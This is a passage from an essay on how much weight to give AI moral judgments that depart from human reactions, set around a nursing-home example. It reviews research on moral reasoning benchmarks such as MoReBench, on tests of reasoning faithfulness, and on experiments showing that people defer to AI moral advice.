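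Being unable to change moral beliefs through emotion can be an advantage. A parent who sees her baby scream during a vaccination might mistakenly conclude that vaccinating babies is wrong. Emotion can overturn sound beliefs as well as bad ones, so Tolstoy's experience also needs other support. A system without feelings would not make the parent's mistake on its own, but it could still learn it from many parents.

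### Whether reasons help

The dilemma concerns the system's authority, but the manager might not need to rely on that authority. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai distinguish deferring to someone from being inspired by them. Sonja defers to Rahij when she takes his word that it is raining. If he points out of the window instead, she sees the rain for herself, and his pointing would be just as useful if he were unreliable. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her paper, which prompts her to think back and find a real mistake.

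If a system objects that a man looks at the floor whenever staff discuss him, their manager can go and watch. If she sees it and feels indignant, the judgment is her own and no longer depends on the system having any access to value. A departure from human reactions that comes with a good reason can therefore be valuable even if the system's verdicts are no better than chance.

This works only if she can assess the reason. Otherwise she might treat a plausible explanation as a sign that the verdict is reliable. What Julia Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem" (*Nature*, 2026) casts doubt on that inference. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the problem is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of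 Large Language Models* (2026) says the model may instead be reproducing patterns from its training data, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that it may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers a hypothesis for how this could happen, called "moral ventriloquism". Training a model as an assistant may teach it the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to such reasoning. The model could then defend a departure from human reactions and its opposite equally well.

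Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, described some possible tests to the University of Alabama at Birmingham's UAB Reporter (2026). He suggests that researchers use unfamiliar questions, because models have probably been trained on the standard ones and commentary on them. He also suggests changing one detail at a time. It matters morally whether a lie to one's spouse is part of a surprise party, but not whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday, and a competent model should respond only to the first difference. May does not think current systems are morally competent, but says future ones might be.

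In the nursing home case, such a test could show whether the stated reason affects the verdict. If the system's stated reason is that the man can hear the conversation, the developer can move the conversation to another room. If the verdict stays the same, that reason did not produce it, or at least not alone. Passing the test would show that the system responds to the reason it gives, but not that the reason is a good one.

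### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests the quality of models' moral reasoning directly. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion names something a response should include or avoid, such as a relevant consideration, and has a weight of up to three points for or against. An AI judge checks a model's reasoning against the criteria.

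The reasoning of 14 models met, on average, 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning left out the possibility that students who relied on the tutors might think less independently and so play worse in tournaments. The models' scores had almost no relation to their performance on tests of mathematics, coding or general reasoning.

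Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these results understate the models' ability. The models had only been answering the question, but their answers were scored against the philosophers' lists of everything a good response should cover. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write lists of criteria, those lists captured 84–89% of what the philosophers' lists contained. The same models' ordinary answers scored 68–72%.

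They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against favouring one line of argument. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording for these criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it. After these revisions to 44% of the criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

It is unclear how much of this increase comes from better measurement and how much from an easier test. AI models rewrote the criteria, and a very small model, Gemma 3 4B, then scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 90.2. It seems more likely that the revised criteria mostly test whether a response mentions the right topics than that small models reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones. But the original scores were also hard to interpret, because there was no proper human comparison. When experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas,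 it scored an average of only 0.53 out of 1.

Zhu and Lazar's comparison of what each side left out is more relevant to departures from human reactions. In 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 instances of a model listing a point that the philosopher had missed, and 2,542 of the reverse. The model alone raised humiliation or shame in 47 instances, and the philosopher alone in four. For respect for dignity, the counts were 50 and four. Models can evidently raise the kind of consideration that untroubled visitors to a nursing home might overlook. But many of the extra points were general advice about how to reason, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations.

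Neither side of this dispute shows that a well-reasoned departure is correct. *MoReBench* reports that a second group of experts, asked to argue for the opposite conclusions in the same 30 dilemmas, scored 0.55 for their reasoning, practically the same as the first group. This is desirable in a test of reasoning, but it means that a high score is compatible with either verdict. Zhu and Lazar say their own results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right reasons.

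### How far users should defer

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) compares two policies for using an AI that is more reliable than its user. Under "preemptionism", the user replaces her own reasons with the AI's verdict, because mixing in her less reliable judgment would only make her less accurate. Lange rejects this policy, partly because users may wrongly assume that the AI has already considered everything they know. He prefers a "total evidence" view, in which the user weighs the AI's verdict alongside her own reasons.

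Lange says a user should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI when the question lies outside the area in which people have validated it, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or when the user knows something relevant that the AI probably did not consider. Lange writes about AI in general, and his examples include medical diagnosis, where doctors can eventually check who was right.

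A moral departure will usually meet at least one of these conditions, because a developer can validate a reaction predictor only as a forecaster of people's feelings, and the people whose reactions it contradicts may be comparably reliable. On Lange's account, the manager should therefore not defer to the objection, but she can still count it as a reason. The system learned from the public, so if it agreed with them that the conversations were harmless, she would not have two independent opinions.

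People do not seem to weigh AI advice in this way. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

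In the first experiment, 189 people read either selfish or altruistic advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers roughly 14 points more selfish than those who read the altruistic advice. Whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy made no significant difference, although participants rated the human as more trustworthy.

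In the second, 490 people first asked an AI for advice on other problems. The researchers had instructed the AI to be useless to half of them. It told one participant, for example, to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance and potted plants. This group rated the AI far lower than the other group did, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced both groups about equally.

The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for selfish advice. A bare recommendation, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, moved answers about seven points in the selfish direction. Adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated, moved answers about seven points in the unselfish direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice if it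 seems good enough, without relying much on the adviser's record or the quality of the reasons given.

The good reasons may have added little because anyone can see the appeal of an extra $100. A reason people had not thought of, such as evidence that a confused man understands more than he seems to, might have a larger effect. The advice was also a mild departure from people's own views, since participants had leaned clearly towards altruism beforehand. On average, it shifted their views without changing which side they favoured.

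If the manager resembles these participants, she will give a system's objection the same weight whether its objections are right 40% of the time or 14%. Nobody can measure those two figures, and showing her the difference would not help much if, like the participants, she takes little notice of an adviser's record. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour advisers that question their users instead of telling them what to do. Such a system might ask the manager whether she would let staff talk that way in front of a patient who could answer back, and leave the verdict to her.
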